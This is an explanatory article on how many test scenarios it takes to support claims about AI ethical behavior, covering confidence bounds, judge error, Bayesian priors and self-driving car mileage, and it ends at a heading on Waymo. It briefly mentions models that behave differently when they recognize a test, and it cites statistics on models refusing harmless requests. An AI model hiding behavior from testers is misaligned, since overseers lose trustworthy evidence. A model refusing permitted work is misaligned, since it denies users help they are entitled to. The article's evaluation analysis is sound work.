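# How many test scenarios it takes to justify claims about an AI system's ethical behavior

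## What a claim about ethical behavior says, and what a test samples

Developers test AI systems before release by giving them a set of situations and scoring the responses. Many of these tests concern ethical behavior, such as whether a chatbot lies, helps a user hurt somebody, or gives advice that endangers the person asking. The developer publishes a pass rate, and readers take it as evidence of how the system will behave in use. But Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that a test may cover thousands of examples, while a deployed model may process billions of queries a day.

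Suppose a model deceives the user in 1 conversation out of 10,000, and an honesty test consists of 500 scenarios that resemble those conversations. The model passes each scenario with probability 0.9999, so it passes all 500 with probability 0.9999^500, or about 95 percent. If it then goes into a product that handles a million conversations a day, it deceives users in about 100 of them, since the expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of uses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, tabulates the chance of a perfect score on larger tests, which at this failure rate is still 37 percent for 10,000 scenarios.

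### What goes into a failure rate

A scenario is a situation that testers put to the system, such as a prompt, a conversation or a simulated task. A trial is one run of the system on one scenario, scored as a pass or a failure. The judge does the scoring and can be a person, a program or, very often, another AI model.

Scenarios and trials are easy to confuse, and published results sometimes do not let readers separate them. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and counted four prompts on which the model produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses. Readers cannot work out the rate per response because the card does not give the number of responses that were more harmful than a refusal.

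Chance affects such a result in two ways. Testers might have drawn other scenarios, and the model might have given other answers to the same scenarios, since language models pick their words partly at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise, and their variances add up to the total. Imagine two models that each fail 1 percent of the time. The first always fails on the same 1 percent of scenarios and never on the rest, while the second has a 1 percent chance of failing on any scenario. Testers cannot tell them apart by running 500 scenarios once. If they run the same 500 scenarios ten times, they get 5,000 informative trials of the second model, but only the same 500 results repeated for the first. Real models fall somewhere between. In tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that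 a single answer disagreed with the majority of 20 answers on about 7.5 percent of prompts.

A failure rate also belongs to a particular mix of situations. It is the probability that a trial drawn from a stated distribution of scenarios ends in a failure. The test distribution is the mix from which the testers drew their scenarios; the deployment distribution is the mix that the system meets in real use, with its frequencies. It might seem that testers should simply sample from real use. For ethical behavior this often fails, because the situations that matter most are rare. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 500 messages would, about 95 times in 100, contain none. Yet the people behind them are numerous. OpenAI put the share of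 weekly users at 0.07 percent, which The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts to about 560,000 people a week. (These figures count how often the situation arises, not how often the model handles it badly.)

Testers therefore pick hard cases on purpose. OpenAI selected test conversations that were likely to draw out bad responses, and warned that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. A test can also underestimate failures. Kaur notes that if failures occur on inputs that are rare in the test but common in real use, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. Setting a limit requires assumptions about how test inputs relate to real ones, and about whether the model behaves the same when it recognizes a test (evaluation awareness). Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests,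 AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. This comparison covers only ordinary use. The test prompts may be more similar to what attackers send, but nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

The system tested may also differ from the system in use. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical products that no test of the model alone can distinguish, because both use the same model. One product passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about medical history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything.

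### Five claims that lean on one pass rate

The statement "All 500 trials passed" describes what happened. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish descriptive statements like this from inferential statements, which also cover cases that weren't observed, and evaluative statements, which treat the measured quantity as a sign of something like safety. Developers and their readers use pass rates to support at least five claims that go beyond description.

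1. The average failure rate is below some value. This takes enough independent trials, drawn from the distribution that the claim names, to push down the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate that the results do not rule out at a stated confidence.
2. This model fails less often than that one. Chance now affects two results, and the difference may be small: by Kaur's figures, 299 clean trials are enough to make a true failure rate of 1 percent implausible, while reliably detecting a cut from 1 percent to half a percent takes about 3,700 trials of each model.
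3. No failure will occur in N uses. At failure rate p the chance of this is (1 − p)^N, so the claim gets harder to support as the product grows; for a 95 percent chance of one clean day at a million conversations, p has to be about 1 in 20 million.
4. No prompt makes failure likely. This concerns the worst prompt, which an average can hide, because a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may come from one prompt in 10,000 that fails every time, and a user who finds that prompt can send it again.
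5. The system has a trait such as honesty. A trait should carry over to situations unlike the ones tested, so the variety of situations matters here in a way that a count of trials does not capture.

Public trust tends to rest on the claim about traits, which current tests are least suited to support. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, its researcher May and colleagues from Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue in a 2026 *Nature* paper that existing methods fall short of proving moral competence, although such proof "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Asking a model about its values doesn't solve the problem, because Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found across 25 models that the values a model reports poorly predict the advice it gives. For example, models that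 endorsed thinking before acting often recommended the impulsive course.

### Why the scoring is hard

Competent people disagree about whether an AI system has failed ethically, whereas a crashed car or a wrong sum needs little interpretation. When OpenAI had clinicians rate responses to users in distress, the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Adding raters does not necessarily resolve the disagreement. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, and their ratings varied most for prompts of middling to high harm. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. These traits explained only about 2 percent of the variance, so the average rating depends slightly on whom the testers recruit.

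One solution is to score models only on cases where people agree. Taubenfeld and colleagues collected ten people's choices on each of 2,262 everyday dilemmas, then compared models with the human consensus on those where at least eight of the ten had chosen the same action. Even then, some leading models went against the consensus in 15 to 20 percent of these cases. This approach makes scoring cleaner but leaves out the contested cases, which are a good part of what people mean by ethics.

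The right answer also depends on who is asking. Advice to fast is harmless to most adults but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge score the same answers to health and money questions with and without a description of an invented user. For highly vulnerable users, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") on a seven-point scale. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied the same rubric to 15,555 real health conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. When the judge also saw what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, the share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four that had looked safe turned out to be unsafe for that person. Both studies relied on AI judges rather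 than clinicians, so the exact sizes of these effects deserve some caution, but the direction is hard to doubt. A test scenario that consists of a single question, with no information about the user, cannot detect this problem.

A model that refuses every request passes any test that counts only harmful answers. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models which refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.84). The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99 percent on safety but answered only 78 to 84 percent of harmless prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found practically no correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused about 41 percent of the harmless requests and still complied with 12 percent of the harmful ones. The two papers disagree about whether the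 two error rates are related, perhaps because they used different models and prompts. Either way, a tester who wants to know both rates has to measure both.

The failure rate therefore depends on the definition of failure as much as on the model, and a claim that gives a rate without the rule for counting failures is not definite. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella scored each health conversation from 1 to 7 by its worst message and, by their own convention, called scores of 3 or below high-risk. By that rule, 21 to 26 percent of conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. With the same responses, counting only scores of 1 would have given 4 to 6 percent, and counting users who received at least one high-risk response gives 52 to 62 percent. Repetition has a similar effect, as Chouldechova and colleagues show. If a prompt has a 1 percent chance of producing a failure in each answer,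 and the testers record a failure when any of 392 answers is bad, they will record a failure for that prompt 98 percent of the time.

### When the judge is wrong

Even with a settled definition, the judge will misapply it now and then. For low failure rates this matters a great deal. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation:

measured rate = (share of real failures flagged × true rate) + (share of good answers flagged × (1 − true rate))

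Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1 percent, and the judge flags every real failure but also 1 percent of good answers. Among 100,000 answers, it flags all 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 good answers. The measured failure rate is then 1.1 percent, eleven times the true rate, and 91 percent of the flagged answers are false alarms. The same effect occurs in screening for rare diseases, a comparison OpenAI makes about its own detection of conversations in which users show distress.

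The error does not always run upward. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge inflates low rates and deflates high ones. If the judge in the example also missed 20 percent of real failures, it would overstate any true rate below about 5 percent and understate any above it. They recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which solves the relation for the true rate:

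true rate = (measured rate − share of good answers flagged) / (share of real failures flagged − share of good answers flagged)

With the figures above, this correction gives exactly 0.1 percent. In practice, the testers have to estimate the judge's error rates from answers that people have also scored, and those estimates are too imprecise for rare failures. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 good answers that people checked. Its false-alarm rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 percent, and the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.6 percent.

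Having people reread every flagged answer removes false alarms but doesn't catch failures the judge missed, which are the concern when a test finds no failures. If the judge misses half of all failures, a true failure rate of 1 in 5,000 will look like 1 in 10,000, and running more scenarios won't reveal the difference.

Judge errors can also distort comparisons between models, because a judge may err more on one model's style of answer than on another's. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true failure rate of 50 percent, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each one's answers correctly. But the mix of missed failures and false alarms differs between the two, so their measured failure rates are 46 and 60 percent.

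## What statistical theory says about the number of tests

The easiest claim to put a number on is that the average failure rate lies below some value. Suppose that a model fails each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances in any other. The model then passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate of p with confidence C needs a test that such a model would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C:

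(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the size of a zero-failure test, in which every trial has to pass:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95 percent confidence | Clean trials for 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

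Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, but raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent takes only about one and a half times as many.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/p. Equivalently, n clean trials give an upper confidence bound of about 3/n. Doctors call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it entered the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 because it is less accurate for smaller ones. When *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, recorded no false alarms on 20 components, the exact upper bound on the false alarm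 rate was 13.9 percent, compared with 15 percent by the rule of three.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, though it is easy to mistake for an estimate. After 500 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.6 percent, but the true rate could be any lower value, including zero.

### When some trials fail

A test with some failures can still support an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is the rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is 5 percent. For n trials, it is about 4.7/n with one failure, 6.3/n with two and 7.8/n with three. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent takes 473 trials with one failure, 628 with two or 773 with three.

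These figures hold only if the tester fixes the plan before testing. Suppose she aims for 299 clean trials, gets one failure, and extends the test to 473 trials, hoping for no more failures. A model that fails exactly 1 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of passing the first stage and a further 2.6 percent chance of passing after the extension. Her procedure therefore provides a little over 92 percent confidence, although she would report 95 percent.

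Clopper and Pearson published the general method in 1934. For k failures in n trials, the upper end of their interval is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with a probability of 2.5 percent, and the lower end is the rate at which k or more would occur with that probability. Statisticians call the interval exact because it contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, whatever that rate is. In *PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how language models adapt to a user's state of mind, human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, a rate of 3.6 percent with an exact interval from 1.9 to 6.1 percent. For Claude alone they found 3 failures in 90 cases, which gives an interval from 0.7 to 9.4 percent.

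Most published error bars treat the failure rate as if it followed a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this approximation usually makes error bars much too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred examples. For 3 failures in 90, it gives an interval from −0.4 to 7.0 percent, which includes impossible negative rates and ends well below the exact interval's upper end. For zero failures, it gives an interval of zero width, however few trials there were. The bell curve fits badly whenever the number of failures is small, so the same problem can occur on tests with thousands of trials if failures are rare.

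Readers also need to know whether a bound is one-sided. The figures in the table above are one-sided, with the whole 5 percent chance of error on the upper side, because nobody is harmed if a model is safer than it looks. The Clopper-Pearson interval described here is two-sided, with only 2.5 percent on the upper side. After 520 clean trials, the one-sided upper bound is 0.57 percent and the two-sided one is 0.71 percent.

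### Why comparing two models costs more

To show that a new model fails less often than the old one, a developer needs a difference that is large compared with the combined chance variation of the two results. The standard formula for the number of trials of each model is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. Setting z₁ to 1.645 gives the tester at most a 5 percent chance of reporting an improvement that does not exist, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives her an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (80 percent power). For a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the formula gives 3,679 trials per model, the figure Kaur reports. With that many trials, the tester can expect about 37 failures from the old model and 18 from the new one, a gap two and a half times its standard deviation. With 299 trials per model, she could expect about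 three failures from the old model and one or two from the new one, a gap that often appears between identical models.

The total of 7,358 trials is about 25 times the number needed to rule out a 1 percent rate in a single model. A two-sided test, which can also detect whether the new model is worse, raises the number to 4,670 trials per model. Detecting a fall from 0.1 to 0.05 percent with a one-sided test takes about 37,000 trials per model.

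In *PresenceBench*, one way of instructing the models led to 6 safety failures in 72 cases, and the plain version led to 1 in 72. The difference is about 7 percentage points, but its 95 percent interval runs from slightly below zero to nearly 16 points, so the sixfold ratio could be due to chance. With only seven failures in total, the paper is right not to claim that the instructions made the models less safe.

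### How far a clean result shifts the odds

A confidence bound gives no direct answer to somebody who has to decide whether a model is safe enough. Kaur approaches that decision by comparing two hypotheses. On the first, the model is unsafe and fails at rate p. On the second, it is acceptable and fails at a lower rate, r × p, where r is usually one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of that result for the unsafe model divided by its probability for the acceptable one:

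likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. With 520 clean trials and an unsafe rate of 0.1 percent, the ratio is 0.77, so a person who began at even odds should still put the probability that the model is unsafe at about 44 percent. If the unsafe rate is 1 percent, the same trials lower that probability to about 7 percent.

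Suppose now that the tester wants the clean result to multiply the odds by τ (tau) or less, with τ set at one half or one tenth, for example. The number of trials required is roughly −ln τ / (p(1 − r)). Kaur's two theorems apply this formula to a tester who can afford at most N trials. They share a boundary:

p_min = −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

The first theorem is that if the unsafe rate is above p_min, a number of clean trials within the budget provides the evidence. The second is that if the rate is below p_min, no number within the budget does, however varied the prompts. The proof is that each further clean trial lowers the likelihood ratio a little, and below p_min the ratio is still above τ after all N trials in the budget. When the budget is 100,000 trials and τ and r are both one half, p_min is about 1.4 failures in 100,000 trials.

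Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and derives from the rule of three. The contribution is a way to find out before testing whether a clean result could matter. The boundary depends on an assumed budget of 100,000 trials, and a developer who can run a million moves it down tenfold. Changing the scoring rule can also move a category across the boundary, since a judge who also counts borderline answers will find failures more often. The tester then has evidence about borderline answers, which may or may not be informative about severe ones.

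The threshold τ need not be arbitrary either. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model makes sense when the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1/L, so the clean result has to supply whatever the prior odds do not:

τ = 1 / (L × prior odds)

If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the threshold τ is 0.01. The table gives the number of clean trials needed for this and other thresholds, with r set to one half.

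| What the clean result supports | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being unsafe fall by half (τ = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall tenfold (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

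Even a handful of trials without a failure supports some upper bound on the failure rate, so Kaur ranks that claim lowest. Every entry in the last column exceeds a budget of 100,000 trials.

One failure can be stronger evidence than a clean result. If an unsafe model fails in 0.1 percent of trials and a safe model fails half as often, a single failure in 520 trials multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 1.54. A clean result shifts the odds less in the other direction. The two shifts are equal when the unsafe model's failure rate is about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), where n is the number of trials and r is the safe model's failure rate divided by the unsafe model's. For 520 trials, that rate is 0.13 percent. At a much lower rate of 1 in 100,000, one failure nearly doubles the odds, while a clean result barely changes them.

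When the unsafe rate is above 0.13 percent, the clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure, by a factor of 1.4 at 1 percent. Kaur uses this to defend benchmarks against their critics, but at 1 percent both results favor the acceptable hypothesis, because a model with that failure rate should fail about five times in 520 trials. The two results point in opposite directions only for unsafe rates up to about 0.27 percent. If the question is whether the model can produce a certain output at all, a reproducible failure largely answers it, while clean results provide little evidence when failure rates are low.

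### When testers search for failures

The scenarios so far have been a fixed list, but skilled testers adapt each prompt to the model's last response. Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to these adaptive searches. Let q₁ be the probability that a search finds a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it finds one in an acceptable model. A search that finds no failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

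If a search succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, one fruitless search divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed list would need roughly 4,400 clean trials to match it when the unsafe rate is 0.1 percent. If the search instead succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, five fruitless searches lower the odds less than one search of the first kind. Both kinds have the same success rate against unsafe models, so readers can't judge what a fruitless search shows unless the tester also reports the success rate against acceptable models.

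These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and real values are hard to get. Measuring q₁ requires trying the search on a model that testers know to be unsafe. Laboratories often have such models but rarely publish how well the search worked on them. Measuring q₀ requires a model that testers know to be acceptable, which is harder to find. If the model being tested recognizes the test, it may also hide behavior that the known unsafe model displayed, and the measured q₁ would then be too high for it.

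Adaptive testing also changes what counts as a trial. When a tester sends a hundred prompts and bases each one on the previous answer, the whole search is one trial. A second trial has to start over with another tester or another random seed, using nothing learned in the first. A search that finds no failures is evidence that such testers can't find a prompt that makes failure likely, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

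### Starting from a prior belief

Ninety-five percent confidence in a bound means that a model with a higher failure rate would do this well on the test less than 5 percent of the time. Many readers take it to mean that the failure rate has a 95 percent probability of being below the bound, but that claim requires a prior, which is a distribution of belief over possible failure rates before the test. Bayes' theorem updates the prior with the test results.

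The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the rate is below p is then 1 − (1 − p)^(n + 1). Ruling out a rate of 1 percent or more at the 95 percent level takes 298 clean trials, compared with 299 under the classical formula. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the difference is always exactly one trial. Despite this close agreement, the uniform prior is not neutral. Before any testing, it gives even odds that the model fails more than half the time, which is implausible for a commercial chatbot.

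The Bayesian calculation also gives the probability that future trials will pass. With a uniform prior, if all n trials so far have passed, the probability that the next m will all pass is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). After 500 passes without a failure, the chance that the next 500 trials will all pass is about even, and the chance that the next million will is about 1 in 2,000. If the system handles a million conversations a day, the developer would need 19 million passes without a failure for a 95 percent chance that the next day's conversations all pass.

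### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades before AI developers did. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined how much evidence a long run without failures gives that software meets such a requirement. If software has run for t₀ hours without failing and an observer has no useful prior knowledge, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). The observer would therefore need to have seen a billion failure-free hours to give even odds to a billion more.

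A strong prior belief can justify a claim that the tests alone can't, but then the conclusion depends mostly on the belief. Littlewood and Strigini imagined an observer who sees software run for 1,000 hours without failing and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. They worked backwards to find a prior belief that would justify this conclusion. In one example, the observer had to believe before the test that the chance was already 45.8 percent, so the 1,000 hours raised it by only 4.2 percentage points.

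In the same year, Butler and Finelli expressed the requirement in years of testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

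Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, they found, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

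Redundancy is the other way to try to reduce the number of tests. Three teams write the same program, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Showing that shared failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system fails rarely enough. The same objection applies to multiplying a model's failure rate by that of the filter that checks its answers, since inputs that make the model fail may well make the filter fail too.

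AI developers can test faster than aircraft engineers because a short conversation takes seconds and thousands can run at once. Butler and Finelli allowed for such cases. A system that receives one input a day, but that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would take 1.3 years to test, while a flight controller would take over a million years. Three million trials, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in a million, equal three days of traffic for the product with a million conversations a day. For chatbots, computing time is therefore often a smaller obstacle than finding three million suitable scenarios and judging the answers. Tasks that take an AI system hours are closer to the aircraft case.

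### Whether strong prior evidence saves tests

Developers can reply that they never start from ignorance, because they know how they trained the model and have earlier models to go by. Such knowledge can reduce the number of trials needed, but the reduction depends heavily on the starting odds. Under Kaur's rule, if an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, a developer who starts at odds of 1 to 10 that the model is unsafe needs half as many clean trials as one who starts at even odds. A developer who starts at 1 to 100 needs none.

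Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to let an assessor use what she already knows about a system without making up the rest. A complete prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, and most of those probabilities will be guesses. In the conservative method, the assessor states only what she can defend, for example that she is 90 percent confident that the failure rate meets some strict target. Many priors fit that statement, and she uses the one that gives the least favorable conclusion about the system.

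For a clean test, the least favorable prior puts the 90 percent exactly at the target and the other 10 percent exactly at the rate that the tester wants to rule out. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the target and C the confidence wanted at the end, the number of clean trials comes to about:

n = ln[(1 − θ)/θ × C/(1 − C)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars. The classical formula requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the cars are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who begins 90 percent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who begins only 10 percent confident of this needs 476 million.

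The same formula works for ethical scenarios. Suppose a developer wants to rule out a failure rate of 0.1 percent and her target is a hundred times lower. If she starts with 90 percent confidence that the system meets the target, about 750 clean trials are enough. With 50 percent confidence she needs about 3,000, which is close to the classical answer, and with 10 percent she needs about 5,200. She therefore saves many trials only if she is already 90 percent sure of something much stronger than the claim she is testing. No number of clean trials can justify claiming a rate below the target, because her stated belief gives no support to any lower rate.

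That 90 percent needs a justification. In the driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues would base it on simple safety systems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means. They note that nobody can do this for the machine-learning parts. Nobody has a comparable proof of a language model's honesty either. A developer could point to a record of safe models, and Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence such a record justifies. Starting from ignorance, after n successes in n attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten safe models in a row therefore give 92 percent confidence in the eleventh, provided that it resembles them and that they really did meet the target.

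Tests of an earlier version help less than one would hope. Suppose one version of the car has driven the 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99 percent confident that a new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80 percent confidence it needs 170 million, more than the first version did. It needs more because the assessor started with 90 percent confidence that the first version met a strict target, but has only the weaker belief that the new version is no worse than the first.

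A failure also adds more to the required testing under this method. To support a bound of about 4 fatalities per billion miles, the assessor with 90 percent prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles if there has been one fatality. If there have been none, the formula above gives about 190 million. Under the least favorable prior, the one fatality is strong evidence that the car never met the target.

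Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much the shape of the prior alone affects the number of tests needed. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean tests give a 99 percent chance that the next 46 uses will all succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three ranges of failure rates and let the rest be as unfavorable as possible. The required number of tests rose to between 39,000 and 47,000. Choosing a complete prior for convenience can therefore cut the apparent need for testing by a factor of about ten, without any evidence to justify the cut. Prior evidence can justify running fewer tests when it is specific and checkable. Such evidence is scarce for the ethical behavior of language models, so the classical numbers are a reasonable starting point.

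### What every number assumes

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability as the probability that it completes the next n tasks without failure, given a stated mix of tasks, a definition of failure and a way of scoring. The formulas in this section depend on the same conditions and also assume that the trials are independent and the system does not change.

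Test scenarios are not independent when they are variations on one another, because a model that passes one will probably pass the rest. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, considered the extreme case, in which every trial must repeat the result of the first. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then passes any number of trials with a probability of 0.9999, and running more of them gives the tester no new information. They also considered an assessor who allows a 5 percent chance that the trials are positively correlated. As clean trials accumulate, her conservative confidence in the system rises at first but eventually falls toward zero, because a very long clean run starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the judge misses failures. This is a worst case, since it allows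 the correlation to be perfect, but it gives testers a reason to check a spotless result before trusting it.

Developers usually break the assumption that the system stays unchanged, because they retrain the model after finding a failure and then test it again. Salako and Muhammad recall a rule from Littlewood and Wright that is more cautious than restarting the count after a repair. It keeps the failure in the count and assumes that the repair changed nothing. Under the uniform prior, the total number of tests required then rises from 4,602 to 9,229 after one failure and to 13,855 after two. Even these numbers are too low if the repair introduced a new fault.

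A test also needs more trials if the judge misses some failures. If the judge notices only 80 percent of them, ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent takes 373 clean trials instead of 299. If it notices only half, the number doubles to 598. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers of a drug trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the doctors looked for them.

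Finally, the scenarios have to come from the distribution that the claim is about. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that covering every category of scenario does not provide an estimate of overall risk. In a test with 100 scenarios in each of ten categories, a model that fails ten times, always in the same category, has a pass rate of 99 percent. Its failure rate in deployment is about 0.01 percent if that category makes up 0.1 percent of real use, but about 5 percent if it makes up half. Testers who know how often each category occurs in real use can reweight the results to correct the estimate, though the bound for each category then rests on 100 trials rather than 1,000.

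## What self-driving cars show about proving safety by mileage

Driving on public roads avoids this reweighting because a car meets each situation about as often as it occurs in traffic, but it requires many miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research institute RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Its main benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To convert miles into years, it assumed 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year.

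### The RAND calculations

Kalra and Paddock first asked how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human one. Each mile counts as a trial in the zero-failure formula:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

The imaginary fleet would need 12.5 years for this. They then asked how many miles it takes to estimate the death rate to within 20 percent. A count of x deaths has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.96/√x, as a share of the count. Setting that share to 0.2 gives the number of deaths that must occur:

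x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

The last question was how many miles it takes to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If H is the human death rate and λ (lambda) the cars' lower rate, the answer is:

n = λ × [z / (H − λ)]²

For cars that are 20 percent safer, λ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting z to 1.645, for 95 percent confidence, gives 5 billion miles. But cars that are 20 percent safer would pass a test of that length only half the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent requires adding 0.842 to z, which increases the distance to 11 billion miles, or 518 years. Kalra and Paddock give both figures, so accounts of their work may cite either one.

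| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 percent below the human one, with 80 percent power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

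The number of miles needed depends heavily on the size of the improvement. Showing a 5 percent improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. Showing an 80 percent improvement would take about 580 million, according to an exact calculation for a plan that allows up to two deaths. The formula gives only 177 million for the 80 percent improvement, which can't be right, since even a record with no deaths takes 275 million. The formula relies on the bell curve, which fails here because cars that safe would have only about 0.4 deaths in 177 million miles.

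Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended pilot programs, and regulations that change as evidence comes in. They also warned that the benchmark changes over time, as the US traffic death rate had fallen from its 1994 level of 1.73 per 100 million miles.

### What Waymo's record shows

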